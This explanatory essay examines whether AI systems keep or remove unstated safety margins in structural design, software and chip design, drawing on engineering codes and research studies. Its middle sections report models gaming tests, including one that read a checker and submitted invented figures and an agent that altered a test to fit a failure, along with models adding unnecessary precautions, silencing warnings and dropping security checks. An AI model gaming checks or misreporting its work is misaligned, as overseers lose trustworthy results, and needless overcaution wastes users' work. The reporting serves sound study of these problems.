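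Long service records would help to separate these, but few exist so far. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) reported plans to use generated parts on Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, and on Mars Sample Return. Even if all 60 of NASA's applications had already flown without a failure, the record would be too short to rule out a fairly high failure rate. If each part had a 1 in 20 chance of failing, all 60 would still succeed about 5% of the time.

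NASA's load tests measured how much the generated brackets could carry, but the published comparison with the human designs relied on calculated stresses. Loading an old part and its replacement until both failed, including in directions the brief didn't cover, would show engineers much sooner which margins the software had moved and which it had removed.

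## Software and chip design: whether unstated safeguards survive

Two versions of a program are easier to compare than two metal parts, because a developer can run both on the same million inputs. AI also does more engineering work in software than in any other field, so software provides more evidence about what happens to safeguards that nobody requested.

An input check is a typical safeguard. Suppose a program divides a bill among customers, and one line rejects a customer count of zero. If every test uses at least one customer, the program passes with or without that line, so the line is an unstated margin. Error handling, which determines what a program does when a file is missing or a connection drops, is often an unstated margin too, as is spare capacity, such as memory reserved for an unusually large file. Tests seldom check any of these. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) reports broad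 agreement that developers test normal behaviour more than abnormal, and cites research on Java programs in which only 13% of tests dealt with exceptional behaviour.

Unlike extra steel, an extra line of code weighs nothing and uses no material, so there is less to gain by removing it, although it takes time to read and may slow the program slightly. Developers can retest software cheaply and often repair it after release. Extra steel usually makes a part stronger, but an extra check can introduce a new error or hide an old one.

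### Extra checks in AI-written code

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that reinforcement learning had left language models "mortally terrified of exceptions", errors that stop a program unless other code handles them. Comparisons between the models' code repairs and human ones give his complaint some support.

*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a bug in a program that decodes position messages from devices. The developers fixed it with one check that enough data remained to read. A language model instead added six checks, three for data that valid messages always contain. Another of its checks created a new bug: if a message was cut short, the program could skip the time field and then read part of the time as the device's status. The program still passed its tests because none of them used a partial message.

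*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) found that some AI repairs added conditions that the developers' own fix did not need, while others left out a necessary check. In one case the developers had broadened a check and the model deleted it.

In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary caution on a larger scale. They gave eight models 200 pairs of programming tasks. The tasks in each pair differed by a single fact that made some precaution unnecessary, such as a guarantee that invalid input could never reach the code. Even with that fact available, individual models took the unnecessary precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate and Claude Opus 5 the highest. The average rate across all eight models was 48.4% without the fact and 24.2% with it.

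Almost 93% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution still passed the task's tests, so the extra precautions would not show up in a pass rate. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably more or less cautious, though with only eight models, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

The experiment shows that models take more precautions than the evidence warrants, but it did not include human programmers, who may do the same. It also counted precautions such as repeated tests, backups and requests for confirmation, which may leave no trace in the finished program. Twenty developers reviewed some of the successful runs and would have accepted 38% of those with unnecessary precautions without changes, compared with 78% of the others. Training models on ratings like these would push them to take fewer unnecessary precautions.

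### Missing checks

Other comparisons with human code found that AI-written code had too few safeguards. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that, on average, 43.1% of AI-written code was less robust than the human version. Common faults included missing checks for empty values and missing error handling. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports a vendor's finding that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI-assisted code changes as in human ones.

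The results also vary by model. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a DeepSeek model's C programs drew 17,010 warnings for failing to check whether a function had succeeded. The counts of an OpenAI model's most common faults in C were closer to those for human-written code.

The evidence on logging, which records what a program does so that people can diagnose failures, is mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Hassan, 2026) examined 4,550 code changes by AI agents in 81 projects. Agents changed the logging less often than humans in 58.4% of the projects, but when they did change it, they added it more densely. When instructions explicitly asked for logging, the agents failed to comply 67% of the time. Humans made 72.5% of the later repairs to the logging.

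These findings can fit with the evidence of extra checks if models put safeguards in the wrong places. A model might check three times for a missing value and never check whether a file was saved. The structural agents made a similar mistake when they designed beams with far too much strength and trusses that failed the structural code. The type of task may also contribute. A bug report describes a particular failure, which probably encourages extra checks, while a request for a new program mostly describes what should happen when everything works.

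### Why training can leave a surplus alone

Models could have learned defensive habits from human code. That would explain ordinary input checks, but it explains less well why a model would add six checks where the developers added one.

An online essay, *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, blames training that penalises crashes and failed tests. In its example, a function looks up a number in a database and, if the lookup fails, records a warning and returns 0. The rest of the program keeps running and is more likely to pass its tests, but it has no way to distinguish the false 0 from a real value.

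Code like this looks defensive, but it hides signs of failure more than it adds safety margin. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025) reports a milder version, in which two AI methods often silenced warnings about missing values by adding guards without correcting the cause. Anyone who measured safety margin by counting a program's checks would include these guards, although some of them make failures harder to find.

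Training on outcomes can also preserve a precaution simply by being indifferent to it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, explain why. Suppose a coding agent has finished its work and passed the required test. It can submit the work or run the same test again, and it will earn the same reward either way. In a common form of reinforcement learning, this choice then contributes nothing to the adjustment of the model:

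Σ ∇π(*a*) × Q(*a*) = *c* × ∇Σ π(*a*) = *c* × ∇1 = 0

Here π(*a*) is the probability of action *a*, Q(*a*) is the expected reward after it, and ∇ is the rate of change as the model is adjusted. Both actions have the same expected reward, *c*. Their probabilities add up to 1, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount.

A design agent that earned the same reward for any safety factor within a range would likewise have no reason to remove surplus steel within that range. It would have a reason if the reward penalized the surplus.

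Luo, Liu and colleagues trained a small coding model by rewarding only successful runs with no surplus or missing checks. After 12 rounds of training, the model was no less prone to surplus checking. The training method compares several attempts at each task, but when the instructions did not specify how much checking to do, all the attempts earned the same reward in 71% of groups.

For example, if a model has an even chance of avoiding surplus work at each of five points, it avoids all of it in only about 3% of runs. If the reward requires avoiding all of it, no run would earn the reward in 78% of groups of eight attempts, and the model would have nothing to learn from. A penalty for each extra test, like a penalty for each extra gram of steel, would probably work better because it would reward partial savings.

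The researchers had more success when they trained the model at the point where surplus work began. On tasks with no stated limit on checking, the share of runs with surplus or missing checks fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, and the median running time fell from 143 to 90 seconds. They also had to train the model not to skip required checks.

Almost all of this surplus was in the agents' testing. At 316 of the 317 points the researchers studied, neither choice changed the program. The result therefore helps explain why outcome training might leave a safeguard in place, but it doesn't show how many safeguards end up in finished code.

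### Requests for speed or simplicity

Safeguards are more vulnerable when a request gives a model some reason to remove them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Usability as a Weapon*, found that requests stressing ease of use could lead models to drop security protections they had previously included unprompted, while still producing working programs. The least effective type of request had this effect in more than half of cases, and the most effective in nearly all.

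The most effective requests explicitly prioritized usability over security, so they are weaker evidence that models sacrifice safeguards unprompted. The other requests allowed a secure solution, but the models often failed to provide one. The researchers chose requests likely to cause the problem, so these rates don't apply to ordinary programming.

Evidence about requests for speed is less direct. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) had models revise code over ten rounds and found the most severe security problems when the prompts stressed efficiency. Those problems could have come from faults in new code or from deleted safeguards. It would be more useful to give a model a program with known safeguards, ask for a faster version, and count the safeguards left.

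Repeated revision can also remove protections when nobody mentions speed. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) followed 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o, an older model. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the programs had more vulnerabilities than at the start. The figure was still 28.6% when the researchers asked for stronger security.

They then added a program that scanned each revision for known types of security fault and rejected any revision that introduced one. The share of series that lost protection without the scanner detecting it rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. The scanner detected patterns of bad code, and deleting a check may leave no such pattern.

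A different method reduced the figure to 2.1%. Before each revision, the system listed important safeguards, such as functions that validate input, and then rejected revisions that removed them. This in effect made unstated safeguards into requirements, but only those the system recognised, partly from function names and partly from their position between a user's input and a sensitive operation.

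Models sometimes remove safeguards by accident. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied models repairing the files that configure cloud computers and networks. By its stricter count, repairs broke a security setting in 231 cases, and the model had explicitly deleted the setting in only 8.2% of them. In others, it lost the setting while reorganising the file to correct an error. Similarly, the generator that weakened household objects did so while changing their appearance, without trying to save plastic.

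### Cheating and trimming

Reinforcement learning may also make models more likely to cheat on the tests that determine their reward. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading hidden answers or altering the code that measured success. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning but had cheating rates of 0% on the standard tasks, so the method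 does not make cheating inevitable. Their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2% on harder versions, although increases that small could be chance.

Cheating on a test is different from trimming a safety margin. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it looked only for three performance figures and a model file, and submitted invented figures with an empty file. The engineering equivalent would be a forged stress report. An optimiser that thins the roof bar to 600 square millimetres isn't cheating, because the bar meets the code.

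Both behaviours exploit the difference between what a test measures and what people want, so the DeepSeek comparison gives some reason to doubt that habits learned from human work will survive strong training on results. It can't be used to predict how often a model will trim margins, since a model might cheat often and still leave surplus checks wherever they don't lower its score. The remedies also differ. Thaman reduced average cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% by making the tests harder to exploit, but even with a tamper-proof test, a model could still trim any margin the test didn't require.

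*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes an agent writing a test for a program that calculates river depth. The test originally required a clear error message when inputs were missing, and the program contained a check meant to produce it. When the program instead failed later, during a subtraction, the agent changed the test to require that accidental failure. The check was still in the program, but another agent could now delete it as unnecessary, and the test would probably still pass.

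### AlphaEvolve and the unneeded bits

In at least one case, AI has safely removed slack from a chip design. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses language models to propose and improve programs, had rewritten part of an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips to leave out unneeded bits. Google accepted the change after verification confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Conventional chip-design software also found this saving at a later stage, so removing such slack doesn't require a language model.

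Suppose a circuit multiplies two whole numbers from 0 to 255. The largest possible answer is 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. If the circuit stores the answer in 20 bits, the top four are always zero. An engineer can prove that those four bits are unnecessary by testing all 65,536 pairs of inputs with and without them and checking that every answer matches.

Larger circuits have too many possible inputs to test them all. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years, so engineers use mathematical proof instead. Proof is harder for ordinary software. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) notes that comparing outputs can't guarantee that two programs are equivalent, and that formal verification works poorly for large programs and complex changes. In *Vulcan* (2025), one AI-written program released the same piece of memory twice, a serious fault that testing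 did not trigger.

Both papers avoid the problem by limiting what the model can change. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, the model chooses from a set of transformations, and a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, checks that each one is legal. In *Vulcan*, a narrower interface kept the generated code away from the operations that had caused faults, and none of the resulting programs had faults of that type.

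Compilers have traditionally preserved unstated safeguards because they must leave a check in place unless they can prove that removing it changes nothing. *ECO* (2025) presents this as a limitation that language models can overcome, since a model can often infer from the surrounding code and comments which changes are safe. A model used this way could find optimisations that a compiler would miss, but it could also remove a check whose purpose nobody had written down.

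Even a complete proof covers only what engineers define as correct. Suppose a satellite's computer has three copies of a circuit, which vote so that radiation damage to one copy doesn't change the answer. Without damage, one copy gives the same answers as three, so a check that assumed undamaged hardware would allow an optimiser to remove the other two. Spare time in each clock cycle protects against heat, falling voltage and differences between chips, so a check of the arithmetic can't assess that margin either.

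### Physical designs that allow a full check

A physical design allows a comparable check only if engineers can cover every condition that matters and trust the calculation for each one. Geometric checks sometimes come close to this. For example, software can simulate a hinged arm moving through its whole range and confirm that it never touches its housing. An optimiser could then safely remove clearance that the arm never uses, provided the check also allows for manufacturing tolerances, wear and expansion in heat.

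The required strength is harder to specify because nobody can list every load, but engineers can sometimes limit the load physically. For example, a relief valve on a tank opens at a set pressure, so the designer knows roughly how much pressure the walls must withstand, provided the valve works. Extra wall thickness would still protect the tank if the valve were blocked.

A manufacturer can also test each finished tank by filling it with water at more than its working pressure. This checks for faults in the steel and welds that calculations from the drawing would miss, but it does not show how strong the tank will be after ten years of corrosion.

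## Design codes, independent checks and the engineer who signs

If somebody checks the result, an AI system can trim a beam only as far as the design code allows, whether or not it tends to keep margins. In the experiment with five design agents, it was the external checker that secured compliance. But codes do not protect the strength that most structures have above the minimum, so an AI system's tendencies still matter for that extra strength. Some of the confidence in the minimums also comes from structures that exceeded them.

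### What codes fix and what they leave open

The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for structural design, apply separate safety factors to loads and materials, called partial factors. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, give the basic check, which in simplified notation is:

γ_F × *e* ≤ *r* ÷ γ_M

Here *e* is a deliberately high estimate of the load's effect, *r* is a deliberately low estimate of the part's strength, and the two γs are the partial factors. The usual factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people, wind and snow. A floor carrying 3 kilonewtons per square metre of each type of load must resist 8.55 (1.35 × 3 + 1.5 × 3), although the estimated load is 6.

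The estimated loads contain their own margin, because real office floors usually carry much less than the codes assume. According to Orr and colleagues, the design loads have changed little since 1862, when New York State wrote 3.6 kilonewtons per square metre into law. A design system can reduce this margin only if it is free to propose its own loads instead of taking them from the code.

Codes also contain rules about what happens after part of a structure fails. In 1968 a gas explosion in one flat brought down a corner of Ronan Point, a London tower block built from large concrete panels, and four people died. MacLeod (2016) points out in *Time to reflect* that the code its designers used dealt mainly with beams and columns cast on site. It did not cover how to connect panels, so many designs neglected the connections.

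Several codes now include a check against this kind of disproportionate collapse. *Hierarchical structures for a robustness-oriented capacity design* (2015) calls this check the alternate load path method. In outline, an engineer deletes a column from the computer model and tests whether the rest of the building can carry its load. To pass, a beam may need extra strength that it will probably never use. A least-weight search given only the ordinary loads would remove that strength, so the check makes this margin an explicit requirement.

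European earthquake rules also require beams to give way before columns do. Extra strength in the wrong place can upset this order. If the columns are 30% stronger than the beams they support, and a cautious designer makes every beam 50% stronger without changing the columns, the columns will fail first. An AI system that kept a generous margin on each beam separately could therefore make the building more dangerous in an earthquake.

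Apart from such rules, codes set no upper limit on strength. Orr and colleagues asked engineers what cap they would accept if a code introduced one. The median answer was 1.5 times the required resistance, and one engineer answered a million times, which is effectively no cap. A cap would add to the existing pressure to remove surplus strength.

Ronan Point also shows that a structure can follow a code that does not suit it. This could happen more often if AI systems produce unfamiliar forms. A program that only checks a design against the clauses of a code will miss problems that the code does not cover.

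### Where the numbers come from

Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, describes how code writers usually proceed. They roughly assess the consequences of each kind of failure, choose an acceptable minimum reliability and translate it into partial factors. They express reliability as an index:

β = −Φ⁻¹(*P*)

where *P* is the probability of failure and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. For most buildings the Eurocodes recommend an index of 3.8 over 50 years, which means a chance of failure of about 1 in 13,800 for each part.

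The translation into factors is called calibration. Faber and Sørensen set out a procedure for it in *Reliability based code calibration*, written for the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023) follow similar steps in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*. They choose a portfolio of typical structural parts and weight each by how common it is. They size every part to meet the code exactly under a trial set of factors, calculate its index, and look for the factors that bring the indices closest to 3.8.

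According to Teichgräber and colleagues, code writers typically assume that society accepts the present level of reliability, so they calculate the average reliability index that existing rules produce and use it as the target. Ditlevsen, in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, considers this the only workable and politically reasonable way to choose a target.

The surplus strength of real buildings affects calibration only through the assumption that the present level of safety is acceptable, because the calculation itself deals with parts that only just pass. People accept that level largely because buildings seldom fall down, but the buildings they have in mind are mostly stronger than the code required. *The vicious circle of corroboration or pseudo-confirmation in science and engineering* (2023) makes the related point that codes keep failure so rare that a standing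 structure is a weak test of the theory behind it. A structure with twice the required strength is an even weaker test.

### A million beams at full utilisation

Suppose a country has a million beams, and a beam at a utilisation ratio of 1.0 has exactly the target index of 3.8. If load and strength follow lognormal distributions with a combined standard deviation of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, a beam with a utilisation ratio of *u* has an index of

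β = 3.8 + ln(1/*u*) ÷ 0.3

The table assumes a mixture of beams with an average utilisation of 0.6, close to Poole's estimate for ordinary practice.

| Utilisation ratio | Beams | Chance of failure in 50 years | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100,000 | 1 in 13,800 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 200,000 | about 1 in 360,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 300,000 | about 1 in 54 million | less than 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 400,000 | practically zero | practically zero |

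Of the million beams, about eight fail in 50 years, nearly all of them among the tenth that were at the limit. If an AI system had sized every beam to the limit of 1.0, about 72 would fail. Every beam would still pass its check, but failures would be nine times as common.

Anyone who judged the code by the original record would have overestimated its safety. Eight failures in a million correspond to a reliability index of 4.3, but the code alone provides only 3.8. The error depends mainly on how many beams were already at the limit. If a quarter of the beams were at each of the four ratios, moving them all to 1.0 would increase failures about fourfold.

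Defenders of the codes can reply that 72 failures is what the code aims at, so the country has lost only extra safety that the code never promised. They can also cite studies that directly calculate the reliability of parts sized to meet the code exactly. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, did this for 810 design cases covering different materials and loads. With the strictest of the three load formulas countries may choose, the weighted average reliability index was 3.74, close to the target. The other two gave 3.51 and 3.48.

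Köhler and colleagues add that after about 20 years of use, nobody has reported higher failure rates from any of the three formulas. This is only weak evidence that the formulas are equally safe. A part with an index of 3.48 is nearly three times as likely to fail as one with 3.74, so if real structures were built right at the limit, the choice of formula should eventually affect failure rates. Spare capacity in real structures may have hidden the difference, or such failures may be too rare to compare.

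*Hierarchical structures for a robustness-oriented capacity design* attributes most collapses to events that standard design does not consider, such as gross errors and rare loads. The illustration also leaves out these events, because the index does not cover them. Full utilisation would cause more deaths than the calculation indicates if surplus strength often absorbs errors, but if it rarely does, the total number of collapses would change by much less than a factor of nine.

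### Uneven factors and hidden safety

Parts that just meet the Eurocodes, with a utilisation ratio of 1.0, vary widely in safety. In Köhler and colleagues' calculations with the strictest formula, the reliability index of such parts ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to a failure chance from about 1 in 120 to about 1 in 290,000.

An optimiser could move designs towards the weaker end of that range without anyone intending it. Köhler and colleagues calculated that reliability would be more even with factors of 1.19 for permanent loads and 2.35 for snow, instead of the present 1.35 and 1.5. By those figures, today's factors give a roof about 3% less strength than it should have if its own weight is four times the snow load, and 26% less if it weighs half as much as the snow. Software that makes roofs lighter increases the share of the load that comes from snow, which today's factors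 cover least well.

The codes partly compensate for this through what Teichgräber and colleagues call hidden safety, which is caution built into the codes' models and maps in addition to the partial factors. For instance, Formichi and colleagues found that snow loads calculated from German weather records averaged only 71% of the loads on the official map. A roof designed for the map's snow load with a factor of 1.5 therefore has a factor of about 2.1 on the load from the records.

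Better modelling can remove this protection. If an AI system is allowed to replace the map with local weather records or a simulated wind tunnel, the greater accuracy makes the design more reliable, but losing the map's conservative bias makes it less so. Teichgräber and colleagues argue that either effect can outweigh the other and that engineers should adjust the partial factors to compensate. The adjustment can be large. For snow, Formichi and colleagues calculated an ideal factor of 1.96 when they allowed for the map's conservative bias and 2.52 when they left it out, although they warn that small changes in the assumptions can alter such results considerably.

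A more accurate AI system could therefore apply every factor in the code and still design less safe roofs than an engineer using a cruder method, even if the utilisation ratios were identical.

Code writers can correct all of this, and they are already revising the Eurocodes. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe continuing discussion of target reliability and load factors for the second-generation Eurocodes. But the first generation has been in use for about two decades, and design software changes much faster.

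Failures would also be slow to reveal a loss of margin. If the million-beam example applied to 100,000 new beams, the expected number of failures in the first five years would be 0.7 at full utilisation and 0.08 with the old mixture, so the most likely number in both cases would be zero. Regulators could detect the change much sooner by collecting utilisation ratios, which design software already calculates.

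### Bridges and the drift of human margins

Human engineers have also removed margins whose purpose they had forgotten. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* summarises Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker's 1977 study of 143 structural accidents. Sibly and Walker picked out a series of bridge disasters: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and the steel box-girder bridges at Milford Haven and near Melbourne around 1970. In each case, engineers had extended a successful type of bridge until a factor that had been minor became critical.

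Tacoma Narrows, a suspension bridge in Washington State, is the clearest example. After studying bridges destroyed by wind, the nineteenth-century engineer John Roebling added stiffening trusses and diagonal cables to his own. They worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind. According to the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), these designers considered the diagonal cables redundant and left them out. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed about 9 tonnes per metre, compared with 46 for the George Washington Bridge of 1931. Tacoma Narrows collapsed within months of opening, in a wind of 42 miles per hour, although investigators found that its design followed accepted practice at the time.

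Roebling's cables had become an unstated safety margin. No rule required them, nobody clearly remembered what they were for, and removing them saved material. The successful bridges gave false reassurance, as a good safety record can. According to Petroski, the government inspector at the Dee disliked that type of bridge but virtually admitted he had approved it because so many others appeared to be working.

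Petroski is also largely responsible for the popular idea that a major bridge fails every 30 years, once a new generation of engineers has forgotten the lessons of the last. The evidence for a regular cycle is poor. Sibly and Walker themselves offered the interval as "a point for discussion". They chose a handful of disasters from a much longer list, and some fit the story of gradual overconfidence better than others. The Tay Bridge, for example, was badly designed, badly built and badly maintained, according to the president of the inquiry into its collapse.

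The prediction for 2000 did not go well either. In the 1990s Petroski thought cable-stayed bridges were the most likely to fail, but none suffered the expected disaster. He then counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, towards the prediction because they swayed alarmingly under crowds and had to close, though neither collapsed. When a motorway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover magazine in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that it "might still be in the range". Brady reports that he later excluded it because its cause was undersized connecting plates, and a theory is very hard to refute if disasters can be included or excluded afterwards.

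The pattern of drift does not depend on the failures coming 30 years apart. Petroski's *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) summarises Sibly's finding that the failures came when spans were growing, designs were becoming more slender, confidence in analysis was rising or factors of safety were falling. Because Sibly looked at failures, his work cannot show how often engineers trimmed a margin without a failure. It does show that the standard set by human practice changes over time, so an AI system that thinned its beams would be speeding up something engineers already do.

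AI could make the drift toward smaller margins more dangerous by speeding it up. Suspension bridge designs became less stiff over decades, and several bridges shook in the wind before Tacoma Narrows fell. Engineers could have reacted to those warnings, though they mostly didn't. A search program could make the same reduction in one afternoon, with no intermediate bridges built to reveal the problem. But if margins shrink because engineers forget past failures, AI may have an advantage. A system can consult an accident report from 1879 as easily as one from last year, provided someone has included old failures in what it checks.

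### Who answers for the design

In the United States, state laws generally require a licensed engineer who did or directly supervised the work to seal the structural drawings of a public building. Software cannot hold a licence, so an engineer who seals an AI system's design is as responsible for it as if a junior colleague had drawn it. A company seeking approval for a large aircraft must show that its design meets the rules. American regulations let it rely on structural analysis alone only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise it must run tests, which should catch some of the errors that optimisation introduces into unfamiliar shapes.

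Developers of recent AI tools also leave the final decision to a person, even when the tools carry out the checks. Qin and colleagues state that the models, analyses and code checks their agents produce still require professional verification. Their system is meant to stop and ask for missing information, and it records each step for an engineer to inspect.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) go further in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* by automating the calculation of the reliability index itself. One agent turns a written problem into a set of uncertain quantities and a definition of failure, another chooses a method, and a third writes the code. Conventional software, rather than the language model, then computes the index. The user confirms or corrects the key decisions along the way.

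This arrangement prevents made-up results, but the user may not recognise a bad assumption when asked to confirm it, because Jeon and colleagues built the system partly for engineers without advanced training in reliability theory. If the user accepts too low a figure for how much the load varies, as the designer of the roof bar did, conventional software will compute the wrong index. The system also analyses one kind of failure in one part at a time, so it does not yet address the collapse of a whole building.

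An engineer's signature gives less protection to unstated margin, the strength a design has beyond what the code requires. An engineer can refuse to sign a frame in which every beam is designed exactly to the code's limit, and may want some spare capacity for fear of being sued. But a British engineer who follows current professional advice on carbon would regard that frame as good work. The law makes the engineer answer for safety but doesn't specify how much strength, if any, safety requires beyond the code.

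### When the checker resembles the designer

*Learning from failure*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, lists inadequate design checks among the common factors in major structural failures, along with calculation errors and wrongly classified structures. A check is most useful when the checker is unlikely to repeat the designer's mistakes, but if both are similar language models, they may well make the same ones.

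Suppose a design agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1 design in 100, and a second model that checks its work misses 1 mistake in 10. If the checker's blind spots are unrelated to the designer's errors, 1 design in 1,000 gets through with a mistake. But if the two models were trained on much the same material, the checker might be unable to detect half of the designer's mistakes. If it still misses 1 in 10 of the rest, it misses 55% of all mistakes, and about 1 design in 180 gets through with one. The checker would appear to cut dangerous mistakes by 90% but would actually cut them by 45%.

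Qin and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 three times on each of 50 standard problems. It failed in 20 of the 150 runs, or 13%, and all 20 failures were on 11 problems. These totals imply that when one run failed, another run on the same problem had at least a 45% chance of failing too. Running the same model again is therefore a much weaker check than its overall success rate suggests. The figures do not show how often two different models fail on the same problems, or whether the repeated failures involved the same mistake. If the mistakes differed, comparing the answers would still reveal that something was wrong.

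Using a conventional analysis program for the arithmetic removes one source of shared error, but a checker that starts from the designer's structural model still repeats the designer's omissions. An independent checker would have to work out the loads and supports again from the architect's drawings and the site before seeing the designer's model. An engineer's rough hand calculation could be more valuable than a second detailed analysis because it would share so little with the first analysis.
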